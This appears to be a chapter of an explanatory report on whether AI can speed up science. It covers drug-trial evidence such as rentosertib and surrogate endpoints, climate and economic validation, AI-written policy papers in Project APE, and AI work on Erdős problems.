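Surrogate measures still sometimes fail to predict whether a new drug will help patients. Novartis's pelacarsen lowers blood levels of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol. In September 2026 the company announced that the drug had not reduced the risk of a major heart attack or stroke in a late-stage trial, according to KSL.

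### What regulators accept

The FDA normally wants evidence that a drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. It also accepts a surrogate measure that earlier trials have validated, so a company can win approval for a blood-pressure drug without counting strokes. For serious diseases, the FDA can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

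Drug approval can still depend on whether patients live longer. In November 2026 the FDA rejected ivonescimab, a drug for one type of lung cancer, because a phase 3 trial hadn't shown that it extended survival (BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*).

Some diseases have too few patients for a randomised trial. In November 2025 the FDA introduced a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments of these diseases, and it has since announced a broader framework that bases evidence requirements on what small groups of patients can realistically provide. BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility* reports that only 5% of rare diseases have an FDA-approved treatment. The pathway may give patients treatment sooner, but a plausible mechanism, which the heart drugs in CAST also had,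 is weaker evidence than a trial.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best-known drug from generative AI. The disease scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Going from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical development took about 18 months, according to the company's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026). Such work usually takes two and a half to four years (BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*).

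The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes its four arms: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day, and placebo. Patients took these for up to 12 weeks while continuing their standard medication. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by 98.4 mL in the 60 mg arm and fell by 20.3 mL on placebo (*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*).

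The difference of about 119 mL is encouraging, but each arm had only about 18 patients. For a measurement like lung capacity, the number of patients needed per arm is n = 2 × 7.85 × (σ/D)², where σ is the standard deviation between patients and D is the difference the trial is meant to detect. With 18 patients per arm, a trial has 80% power only if the drug has a very large effect, about 0.93 standard deviations. Small trials can also exaggerate an effect by luck, and this is more likely when the result comes from the best of three doses, as it did here with 60 mg. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the researchers called for longer trials with more varied patients.

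The phase 3 trial began in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. If half of them receive the drug, the smallest effect the trial can detect is about a third the size of the smallest phase 2a could detect. The main endpoint is again lung capacity, and the trial also records the time until each patient's disease worsens. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all goes well.

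Insilico has also reported that rentosertib reduced patients' biological age according to six "ageing clocks", AI models that estimate age from proteins in the blood. The clocks are surrogates for health and lifespan, and scientists disagree about how informative they are. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the drug encouraging but said "we do not yet have a definitive trial" (Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows*).

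### Success rates of AI-originated drugs

The most cited count, by Jayatunga and colleagues, covers drugs from AI-focused biotechnology companies. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports its results as 21 successes out of 24 in phase 1 (88%) and 4 out of 10 in phase 2 (40%).

The phase 1 result looks better than the industry's historical rate of 40% to 65%. If the true rate were 65%, the chance of at least 21 of 24 drugs succeeding would be only about 1%. But this calculation assumes a fair sample. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that many outcomes come from the companies' own announcements and that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, critics also note that most AI programmes work on well-understood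 biology, where safety problems are less likely.

A 40% success rate in phase 2 is about average for the industry according to some reviews, but higher than the 29% average used by the data company PitchBook. Even with a true rate of 29%, at least four of ten drugs would succeed about 32% of the time, so the result is compatible with no advantage. A newer figure for AI drug developers is 45%, compared with 29% for the industry, though PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* cautions that the data are still limited.

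*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a likely explanation for the difference between the phases. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body handles it, and AI systems are good at designing molecules that do well on these tests. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which depends on biology that researchers may not yet understand.

Several failures fit this explanation. Recursion reported limited efficacy for its drug REC-994, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, which also lists setbacks at Exscientia and BenevolentAI. Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early-stage trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Isomorphic Labs has raised at least $7.7 billion but has not yet started a clinical trial, according to BioSpace.

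No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, in November 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, with a decision due in early 2027. In two phase 3 trials, 33.4% and 25.2% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1% on placebo and 2.9% and 4.3% on apremilast, an existing drug (Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*). But its discoverers at Nimbus Therapeutics used physics simulations as well as machine learning, and the target was already known. Nimbus's head of research rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug".

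### Proposals for faster trials

AI can search medical records for people who qualify for a trial, which saves staff from reading charts. Tomašev and colleagues think this may ease recruitment but won't remove obstacles such as distrust or distance. According to its registry entry, rentosertib's phase 3 trial is expected to have its main results in October 2029, about 37 months after the first dose. Even if Insilico recruited every patient on the first day, treatment would still take 12 months.

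In an adaptive trial, researchers can check the data partway through and stop early if the answer is clear. AstraZeneca ended a phase 3 lung-cancer trial of volrustomig after an interim check showed that it would probably miss its survival goals (Gardner, 2026, *AstraZeneca scraps Phase 3 trial of new bispecific in lung cancer*). However, each extra check increases the risk of a false positive. Five evenly spaced checks at the 5% significance level raise the overall false-positive rate to about 14%, so researchers must set a stricter threshold for each check.

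A platform trial tests several drugs against one shared control group. Three separate trials with 3,200 patients per arm need 19,200 patients, but a platform trial with three drug arms and one control arm needs 12,800. In 2020 Britain's RECOVERY platform trial tested several covid-19 treatments and found within about three months that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, reduced deaths. It was fast because hospitals were full of eligible patients and it measured deaths over only 28 days. A platform trial for Alzheimer's disease would also need fewer patients than separate trials, but it would still have to wait for the disease to progress.

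**Simulated patients.** Some companies predict the results of a trial by running it on virtual patients. KSL reports that BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up, shared forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known, and that five of the first six were right. This is a fair test, but a small one. Four of the six drugs disappointed, so predicting disappointment every time would have been right four times.

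The simulation's incorrect prediction was that pelacarsen would work. The company's co-founder, Bragi Lovetrue, said "we got the mechanism wrong" because the model left out inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein. Because a simulation can't reveal an effect that its builders left out, Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to filter candidates, not to replace trials.

**Organ models.** Small cultures of human cells that imitate an organ can show that some drugs are toxic before phase 1. Since 2022, US law has let companies use such tests in place of some animal studies. This shortens the work before human trials but not the trials themselves.

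In September 2026 the FDA opened a pilot programme that lets companies submit parts of an application for a first human trial as they finish them. First-in-human trials can take up to two years in the United States and are much faster in China and Australia, according to FDA (2026). The pilot doesn't change the legal standards for these trials, according to National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times*, and it leaves phases 2 and 3 as they are.

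### How much shorter could trials get?

People who expect AI to greatly speed up medicine hope mainly to avoid failed trials. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the simulation company QuantHealth, told KSL that the industry should ask "how to run fewer trials that are going to fail". He thinks it may no longer be ethical by 2027 to 2029 to enrol patients in a trial that will probably fail, though he agrees that human trials will always be necessary.

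If 12% of drug candidates are approved, companies test about eight for each success. Doubling the rate to 24% would cut this to about four and free many patients for other trials. Each successful drug would still spend as long in trials as before, unless it also had a larger effect.

Others think biology sets a minimum time for testing treatments. Tomašev and colleagues write that "AI agents cannot accelerate biological time", and that treatments for cancer, chronic conditions and brain diseases need years of monitoring. ProMarket argues that AI has made the cheap part of drug development cheaper and left the expensive part unchanged. Andy Plump, Takeda's head of research, doubts that AI can make definitive predictions yet. BioinvestGPT has forecast that zasocitinib will fail in phase 2 trials for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, with results due by the end of 2026.

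So far the evidence favours the sceptics. IQVIA, a company that analyses and runs trials, found that total development times had grown to match the longest of the past decade, although AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a 75% success rate in phase 1 (IQVIA (2026)). Most of the drugs behind these figures began development before the latest AI models, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the newest systems could help.

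How quickly a trial can check an AI-designed drug probably depends on the disease. Psoriasis patients can see a large effect on their skin within 16 weeks, so a better drug and quicker recruitment could shorten a trial considerably. A drug to prevent dementia in healthy 50-year-olds might need decades of follow-up, unless scientists find a surrogate measure as reliable as blood pressure is for stroke. AI might suggest one, but researchers would first need long trials to show that changing it prevents dementia.

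## Macroeconomics, ecology and other sciences that cannot rerun their subject

Climate scientists have only one atmosphere and macroeconomists only one world economy, and they can't return either to its starting point to see what would have happened under a different policy. By contrast, doctors can test a dementia drug by giving it to some people and a placebo to others, even though the trial may take decades.

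### Weather and climate

Climate projections rest on much the same physics as weather forecasts, but scoring a fifty-year projection takes fifty years, compared with ten days for a ten-day forecast.

AI has therefore made fast progress on weather. Google DeepMind trained its 2023 model GraphCast on weather records from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on later years. It beat the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on about 90% of 1,380 measures. ECMWF has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

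Forecasters check a weather model by starting it from the weather at a given moment, letting it predict the next ten days, and comparing the result with what satellites, balloons and weather stations then measure. Two forecasts a day give 730 tests a year.

Even this check can favour unrealistic forecasts if it uses average squared error. Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 mm in both towns the other half, so the average squared error is 50. A forecaster who predicts 5 mm for both towns is always wrong by 5 mm, so the average squared error is 25. The second forecast scores better even though it describes weather that can't happen. AI models trained to minimise squared error produce blurry forecasts for this reason. Newer models produce many possible outcomes, and forecasters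 check whether events with a 30% forecast chance happen about 30% of the time.

A climate projection depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, so it may be wrong only because the emissions estimate was wrong. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues allowed for this in 2020 when they compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. As published, ten projections matched the measurements, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for the actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences.

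Volcanic eruptions also test climate models. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen's team at NASA used a model to predict that the volcano's haze would cool the planet by about half a degree Celsius, and it did. This confirmed that the model responded correctly to a short shock, but not that it would respond correctly to a century of warming.

The weather records that AI climate models learn from contain no examples of a world three degrees warmer. NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning, reproduced decades of past climate when given the sea temperatures, but its developers reported that it doesn't extend to substantially different climates. Researchers can check whether an AI model agrees with a physics simulation of a warmer world, but a model that agrees would share the simulation's errors.

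### Few independent cases

The committee that dates American recessions counted 12 between 1948 and 2020. Suppose a researcher wants a rule that predicts whether the recovery from each will be fast or slow. A rule that guesses at random gets all 12 right with probability 1/2¹², or one in 4,096. A perfect record looks impressive if somebody proposed a single rule in advance, but an AI system that tries 30,000 random rules will find about seven that have one.

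Each new recession should eliminate about half of the useless rules, so reducing seven to one would take about three recessions. At the past rate of one every six years, that would take about 18 years.

Adding data from other countries gives macroeconomists less new evidence than the number of countries suggests. The financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020 each caused recessions in most rich countries at once, so 30 countries provide far fewer than 30 independent cases for either event.

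### Causes that move together

Governments often respond to a recession in several ways at the same time. In this invented example, the central bank cuts interest rates and the government raises spending in each of three recessions:

| Recession | Interest-rate cut (percentage points) | Extra spending (% of GDP) | Extra growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
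| C | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

One economist concludes that each point off interest rates adds half a point of growth and that government spending has no effect, while another concludes that spending 1% of GDP adds a full point of growth and that interest rates have no effect. Both explanations fit every row of the data exactly, as do many mixtures of the two. But if the central bank cuts rates by two points and the government leaves spending alone, the first economist expects an extra point of growth and the second expects none.

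Economists call this the identification problem. More recessions like these three wouldn't solve it, because spending would always be half the size of the rate cut. Economists need a case in which one changed without the other.

Climate scientists have a similar problem. Greenhouse gases warm the planet and haze from pollution cools it, and both increased during the 20th century. A model in which the climate is very sensitive to greenhouse gases and haze cools it strongly can match past warming just as well as a model in which both effects are weaker. But the two models predict different amounts of warming as the air gets cleaner and greenhouse gases keep building up.

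AI systems can now write a convincing paper for each of several competing explanations of the same finding. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov had a language model write four papers about each of 95 patterns in stock returns. Each of the four explained the pattern with a different theory, such as that investors react slowly to news. They began with more than 30,000 possible patterns and generated the 380 papers in twelve hours, according to Moneycab's *KI erstellt blitzschnell wissenschaftliche Werke*. The patterns had passed strict statistical tests, which a reader could rerun to confirm the numbers, but that wouldn't help the reader choose between the four theories.

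### People react to policy

Even a relationship that has held for decades can break down when a government bases policy on it. Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expect:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose that for years everybody expects inflation of 2%, while actual inflation varies around that figure. An economist who plots unemployment against inflation finds that the data fall exactly on the line unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × inflation. The line implies that a government could hold unemployment at 4% by accepting inflation of 4%.

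Suppose a government lets inflation rise to 4% to reduce unemployment from 5% to 4%. In the first year, unemployment falls as planned. Then workers and firms come to expect 4% inflation and build it into wages and prices. The difference between actual and expected inflation disappears, and unemployment goes back to 5%. Something like this happened in the 1970s, when many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

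An automatic evaluator wouldn't have caught the mistake. If the economist had held back half of the old data, the line would have predicted it perfectly, because people's expectations were the same in both halves. Held-out data can check a forecast only if conditions stay the same, and a new policy changes them. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

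### Slow and local ecosystems

Ecologists can run experiments on plots of land, but plants and soils change slowly. The Park Grass Experiment in England, which tests the effect of fertilisers on a meadow, has been running since 1856.

Short experiments can give the wrong answer. Peter Reich and colleagues exposed grassland plots in Minnesota to extra carbon dioxide for 20 years and compared C3 and C4 grasses, which photosynthesise in different ways. Theory predicted that extra carbon dioxide would help C3 grasses more. It did for the first 12 years, so a ten-year experiment would have confirmed the theory. In the next eight years the pattern reversed, and the C4 grasses benefited.

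Results from one place may also not apply elsewhere. A field in Minnesota and a forest in Borneo have different species, soils and rainfall, so ecologists would have to repeat the experiment in many places. An AI system can propose many hypotheses about grassland, but that doesn't shorten the experiments needed to test them.

### Small studies exaggerate

*The Power of Bias in Economics Research* (Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos, 2017) surveyed 159 areas of empirical economics, with more than 64,000 estimates from over 6,700 studies. Median statistical power was 18% or less. Nearly 80% of the reported effects were too large, typically by a factor of two, and a third by a factor of four or more.

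Low power leads to exaggerated estimates because researchers tend to report the ones that pass the significance test. Suppose a policy's true effect is 1, and the standard error of a typical study is also 1. An estimate has to exceed 1.96 in size to be significant at the 5% level, which happens about 17% of the time. Significant estimates are then at least 1.96 times as large as the true effect, and about 2.5 times as large on average. Selecting significant results produces this exaggeration even if the researchers do everything else correctly.

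Low power also makes a significant result more likely to be false. If one in five tested claims is true (p = 0.2) and α = 0.05, the formula for checking implies that 80% of significant results are true at 80% power, but only about 47% at 18% power. Raising power from 18% to 80% would take roughly seven times as much data. A microeconomist can perhaps collect that much, but a macroeconomist studying recessions is limited to those that have happened.

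Low statistical power is also a problem in other observational fields. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues found a median power of about 10% across 16,649 tests from political science. Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2023) estimated that studies in ecology and evolutionary biology had an average power of 15% and exaggerated effects about fourfold (*Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude*). These figures are approximate because the surveys estimate the true effect by averaging published results, which may themselves be biased.

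An AI system that learns from such papers will overestimate how large effects usually are. If it uses published effects to plan a new study, the study will be too small.

### Same data, different answers

Researchers can also disagree about what the same data show. Several projects have tested this by giving many teams the same dataset and question.

In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould and colleagues recruited 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists. Some teams estimated how much competition with siblings affects the growth of blue tit chicks, using measurements from an English wood where researchers had moved chicks between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller. Other teams estimated how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings, using counts from 351 plots in Australia. The teams chose their own methods, which other scientists reviewed.

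| Conclusion | Blue tit teams | Eucalyptus teams |
|---|---|---|
| Negative effect | 64 | 18 |
| No effect | 5 | 31 |
| Positive effect | 0 | 6 |
| Mixed | 5 | 8 |

The blue tit teams generally agreed that siblings slow growth, but their estimates of the effect, expressed as correlations, ranged from −0.91 to 0.36, with an average of about −0.34. For eucalyptus, 15 of the 79 estimates were significantly negative, 11 significantly positive and 53 not significant.

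One blue tit team produced both the highest and the lowest estimates by applying almost the same model to the chicks' weight and to their leg length. The model included two counts of the brood, one from just after the researchers had moved the chicks and one from day 14. The counts were so similar that the model couldn't reliably separate their effects, and a small difference between the weight and leg data was enough to swap the effects it estimated for them. This is the same problem as with the interest rates and the spending.

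A few extreme results caused most of the variation for eucalyptus. Three of them came from very small subsets of the data, one with only 18 plots. Without the extreme results, the analyses differed about as much as separate studies would by chance, which is still too much because all the teams had the same plots.

Peer review didn't help identify the unusual analyses. Reviewers showed essentially no agreement about which analyses were good, and poorly rated analyses were no further from the average than well-rated ones. Teams with a self-described statistics expert varied just as much.

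Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran a similar test in social science. They asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams received survey data from 31 countries and submitted a plan before running their analyses. They produced 1,253 models, of which about 25% showed a significant negative effect, 17% a significant positive one and 58% neither. Some teams reported two conclusions, giving 89 in total:

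- 54 rejected the hypothesis.
- 23 supported it.
- 12 considered it untestable with these data.

Breznau and colleagues identified 107 decisions that teams had made, such as which countries to include, and tested whether these explained the differences between the teams' results. More than 95% of the variation remained unexplained. The team members' expertise and prior beliefs explained almost none of it either.

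Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, think this overstates the disagreement. They point out that 90% of the estimates lie between −0.037 and 0.037 standard deviations, while a conventional "small" effect is 0.2. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. On this reading, most teams found roughly the same thing, that immigration has little effect on support, but described it differently.

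Their objection is convincing for the immigration study, and is a reason to compare effect sizes before counting how many are significant. It applies less well to the blue tit data, where the effect sizes varied widely.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, later used the immigration data to report that teams in favour of immigration tended to find more positive effects. But Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, traced the result to a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams. After they corrected it, the bias was no longer significant. They could find the error because the data and code were public, so at least some mistakes in an analysis are easy to check for.

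Some of the variation between teams may come from vague questions. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* cites a re-analysis of a study in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The re-analysis found that the teams had interpreted the question in four different ways. Making the question more precise takes little effort and would probably remove some disagreement.

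AI could greatly reduce the work involved in studies like these, since one system could analyse the same dataset a hundred times in an afternoon. But copies of one model probably tend to make similar choices, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between a hundred independent teams.

### Policy papers written by AI

Governments adopt far more policies than economists evaluate. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich launched Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) in February 2026 to try to close this gap with AI, according to *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). The project's AI agent chooses a question, downloads public data, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* reports that 11 models from seven companies help rank ideas, audit code and review drafts, so that no model judges its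 own work.

One APE paper found that Switzerland's ban on new second homes substantially reduced investment in construction. About three-quarters of APE papers use difference-in-differences, which compares changes in a place that adopted a policy with changes in a similar place that didn't.

The best-known example is from 1992, when New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after:

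| State | Average staff before | Average staff after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.1 |

Average staffing per restaurant, in full-time equivalents, rose by 0.6 in New Jersey and fell by 2.1 in Pennsylvania. The estimated effect of the minimum wage increase is therefore 0.6 − (−2.1) = 2.7 extra staff per restaurant, when many economists had expected job losses. The subtraction is easy to check, but it measures the effect of the increase only if New Jersey's restaurants would otherwise have changed in the same way as Pennsylvania's. Nobody observed New Jersey without the increase, so the evidence for this assumption has to be indirect, such as similar trends in the two states in earlier years.

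APE judges its AI-written papers in a tournament that includes human papers from two leading journals. A language model compares two papers at a time without being told which one a human wrote, and it judges each pair in both orders in case it favours the first paper. The human papers win 82.9% of their matches against AI papers (Li 2026, *The Ideation Bottleneck*).

Li used language models to score 912 APE papers and 41 human ones, rating ideas and execution separately. Two models trained for the purpose rated the ideas, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which also judges the tournament, rated the execution. Idea quality accounted for about 71% of the gap between AI and human papers. The AI papers were about as good as the human ones at robustness checks, which test whether a result holds after small changes in method, but much weaker at explaining why a policy had its effect. Only seven of the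 912 beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution.

The models that rated the ideas had learned from past publication decisions, so their scores may partly measure how much a paper resembles work that journals publish. The execution scores may share the biases of the tournament's judge. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compared three AI reviewers on 75 AI-written papers. Gemini's and Claude's rankings were very similar (a correlation of 0.91), but GPT-5.4's correlated only weakly with the other two (about 0.32). In a larger test on economics papers, *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) found that a language model could tell good papers from bad ones but showed biases.

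A tournament also can't show whether a paper's conclusion is correct. Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner therefore had an AI verifier look for errors in 1,000 APE papers. The verifier found errors in all of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, and 842 had at least one severe error, some of which invalidated the main result. *HLER* (2026) identifies two weaknesses of APE's full automation, invented hypotheses and too few checks on whether a study is feasible.

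For comparison, *The Economist* and the research-checking company Refine examined 100 papers accepted by five top economics journals in 2026. AI models flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, and a person reviewed the serious ones. About one paper in ten had a grave error. The two checks used different methods, so we can't tell from them exactly how much worse APE's papers are. It is also unclear how many of the verifier's alarms were false, which matters when it flags every paper.

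Even if the verifier is right that the other 158 papers have no severe errors, their estimates could be wrong if the places that adopted a policy were already changing differently from the places that didn't. The verifier can flag an implausible comparison, but it can't observe what would have happened in the adopting places without the policy.

### Ways to get a test

In a natural experiment, an accident, a border or a legal deadline separates causes that usually move together, as the border between New Jersey and Pennsylvania did. Researchers can then check the effect of one policy in one place, often for the price of a survey or a set of public records. They can still disagree about the result. David Neumark and William Wascher used payroll records from restaurants in the same two states and found that employment had fallen in New Jersey. Card and Krueger then found little effect in official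 employment records. AI can search laws and records for more natural experiments, as APE does, but it can't create one where no suitable event has occurred.

**Registered forecasts.** Researchers can publish a forecast before the outcome is known so that they can't adjust it afterwards. This takes almost no effort apart from waiting, but it may take many forecasts to show that a forecaster has any skill. Distinguishing someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who guesses at random, with 80% power, takes about 194 independent yes-or-no forecasts. A weather model that makes two forecasts a day would produce that many in a little over three months. An economist who forecasts whether growth will rise or fall each quarter would need about 48 years.

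An economist could reach 194 forecasts sooner by covering many countries and industries, but would need more than 194 because the outcomes are related. A good forecast also doesn't prove that the economist understands the cause. A falling barometer predicts storms without causing them, and a government that wants to change the economy has to know what causes what.

Text up to 2025 includes accounts of the 2008 financial crisis, so asking a language model trained on that text to "predict" the crisis tests its memory. A fair test uses events that happened after the model's training ended, just as CASP uses protein structures nobody has published. Because agencies revise economic statistics for years, the test's organisers must decide beforehand which version of a figure counts.

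David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff ran this kind of test on 97 measures that academic papers had claimed could predict stock returns. Returns from using the measures were 26% lower than in the original paper between the end of its data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop shows that some of the original patterns were partly luck. Much of the further drop probably came from investors who read the papers and traded on them, an example of the Lucas critique.

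**Field experiments.** Researchers can also assign some policies at random, as in drug trials. In Kenya, economists gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households and used a lottery to decide which villages were eligible. This let them measure effects on neighbours and local shops as well as on the recipients, and they estimated that each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50. The transfers alone cost more than $10 million, and the result may not apply to a rich country or to a payment that covers a whole nation. Researchers cannot test interest rates this way because no central bank will set them at random.

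Field experiments can also test the cheaper methods. In 1986 Robert LaLonde took a job-training programme that had chosen its participants at random, so its true effect was known. He estimated the effect as if there had been no experiment, by comparing participants with people from ordinary surveys. Many of the standard methods gave answers far from the experimental one. Researchers could test APE the same way, by giving it observational data on policies already tested in experiments, hiding the experimental results, and counting how often it gets the right answer. This would measure s and α directly, though only for policies that can be randomised.

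### Theory and evidence in economics

Economic theory is much easier to check than economic evidence, because its results follow from stated assumptions. Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University tested AI on theory papers and found that it makes a suspected flaw less work to check but doesn't yet reliably replace the person who notices the flaw, according to Hindustan Times. Proof assistants could take over part of the checking, which is the aim of the economics libraries written in Lean.

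But theorists can prove opposite conclusions from different assumptions. Suppose a town has one employer, and each worker brings in $15 an hour. One person will work for $10 an hour, a second for $12 and a third for $14, and the employer must pay them all the same wage. It makes $5 an hour by hiring one worker, $6 by hiring two and $3 by hiring all three, so it hires two at $12. If the government sets a minimum wage of $14, hiring a third worker no longer raises the pay of the other two. The employer now makes $1 an hour from each worker and hires all three, so the minimum wage has created a job.

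If many employers compete for the same workers and already pay close to $15 an hour, a minimum wage of $14 does nothing and one of $16 destroys jobs. Lean could verify this argument in a fraction of a second. It can't determine whether the argument describes New Jersey's restaurants, a question economists have been arguing about since the 1990s.

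## Whether a correct result is new and whether it matters

A proof can show that a theorem is true without showing whether someone had already proved it or whether anyone needed it. Mathematicians have faced both questions repeatedly since AI systems began working on Paul Erdős's problems.

### Ten problems that were already solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and partial results on another eleven. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

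Bloom started the site in 2023 for his own use because he found it hard to keep track of which problems had been solved, Quanta Magazine reports. Labeling a problem "open" on the site reflects his current belief, and he says in a disclaimer that he may not know of a paper that solves it. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, explain that in practice "open" means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one.

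Some of the solutions were very hard to find in the literature. Problem 1043 concerns the region of the complex plane where |f(z)| is at most 1, for a polynomial f with leading coefficient 1. If f(z) = z, the region is a disc whose shadow is 2 wide in every direction. The question is whether every such region has a shadow at most 2 wide in some direction. Christian Pommerenke answered no, with a region whose shadow is wider than 2.386 in every direction. His answer is a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. Even the published review of the 1961 paper does not mention it.

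A 1984 paper solved Erdős problem 515 by proving a more general result, but it used different vocabulary and did not mention Erdős or the problem. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, and any of the citing papers might have contained the answer. GPT-5 Pro found the answer on its first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's webpage.

### From 700 problems to four new answers

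Google DeepMind ran a larger test in December 2025. Its research agent, Aletheia, attempted all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open, and used an AI verifier to discard answers that looked wrong. Mathematicians graded the rest. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report how many were left at each step:

| Step | Problems left | Share of previous step |
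|---|---|---|
| Listed as open | 700 | |
| AI verifier judged the answer possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
| People could give a definite verdict | 200 | 94% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 32% |
| Answered the question as intended | 13 | 21% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 31% |

A proof checker could have helped only to narrow the 200 answers to the 63 correct ones. Of those, 59 failed for reasons unrelated to logic.

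Fifty of them answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Most of these misreadings came from ambiguous terms. A "convolution", for example, combines two functions f and g by adding up products f(a)g(b). In an additive convolution, the value at 6 uses pairs that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4. In a Dirichlet convolution, it uses pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. A question that is hard for one kind may be easy for the other. Bloom's site explains which conventions it uses, but Aletheia hadn't received the explanation. Problem 75 was faulty because Erdős himself had misstated it in a paper.

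The remaining nine correct answers were already in the literature. In five cases Aletheia had found the published solution, and in the other four it had worked out its own solution and people later discovered an earlier one.

Checking for earlier solutions took longer than checking the proofs. At one point the researchers thought nine of the answers were new. The number fell as they searched further, again when they showed the solutions to outside experts, and again after they published. *From Solvers to Research* still gives the number as five. It also warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia looked up and nobody has confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

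### Copying without knowing it

Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI system reproduces an argument from its training data without crediting it. They read Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure that it hadn't taken its four rediscovered solutions directly from the published ones, but it could still have absorbed them during training. Its counterexample for problem 397 turned out to answer a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

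Bubeck and colleagues describe a clearer case, a question about graphs that Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered about for years. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a clique is a group of points that are all joined to one another. The question is how many graphs on n points are needed so that every clique shares an odd number of lines with at least one of the graphs. For three points, a single triangle is enough, because it shares one line with each pair of points and three with the whole group.

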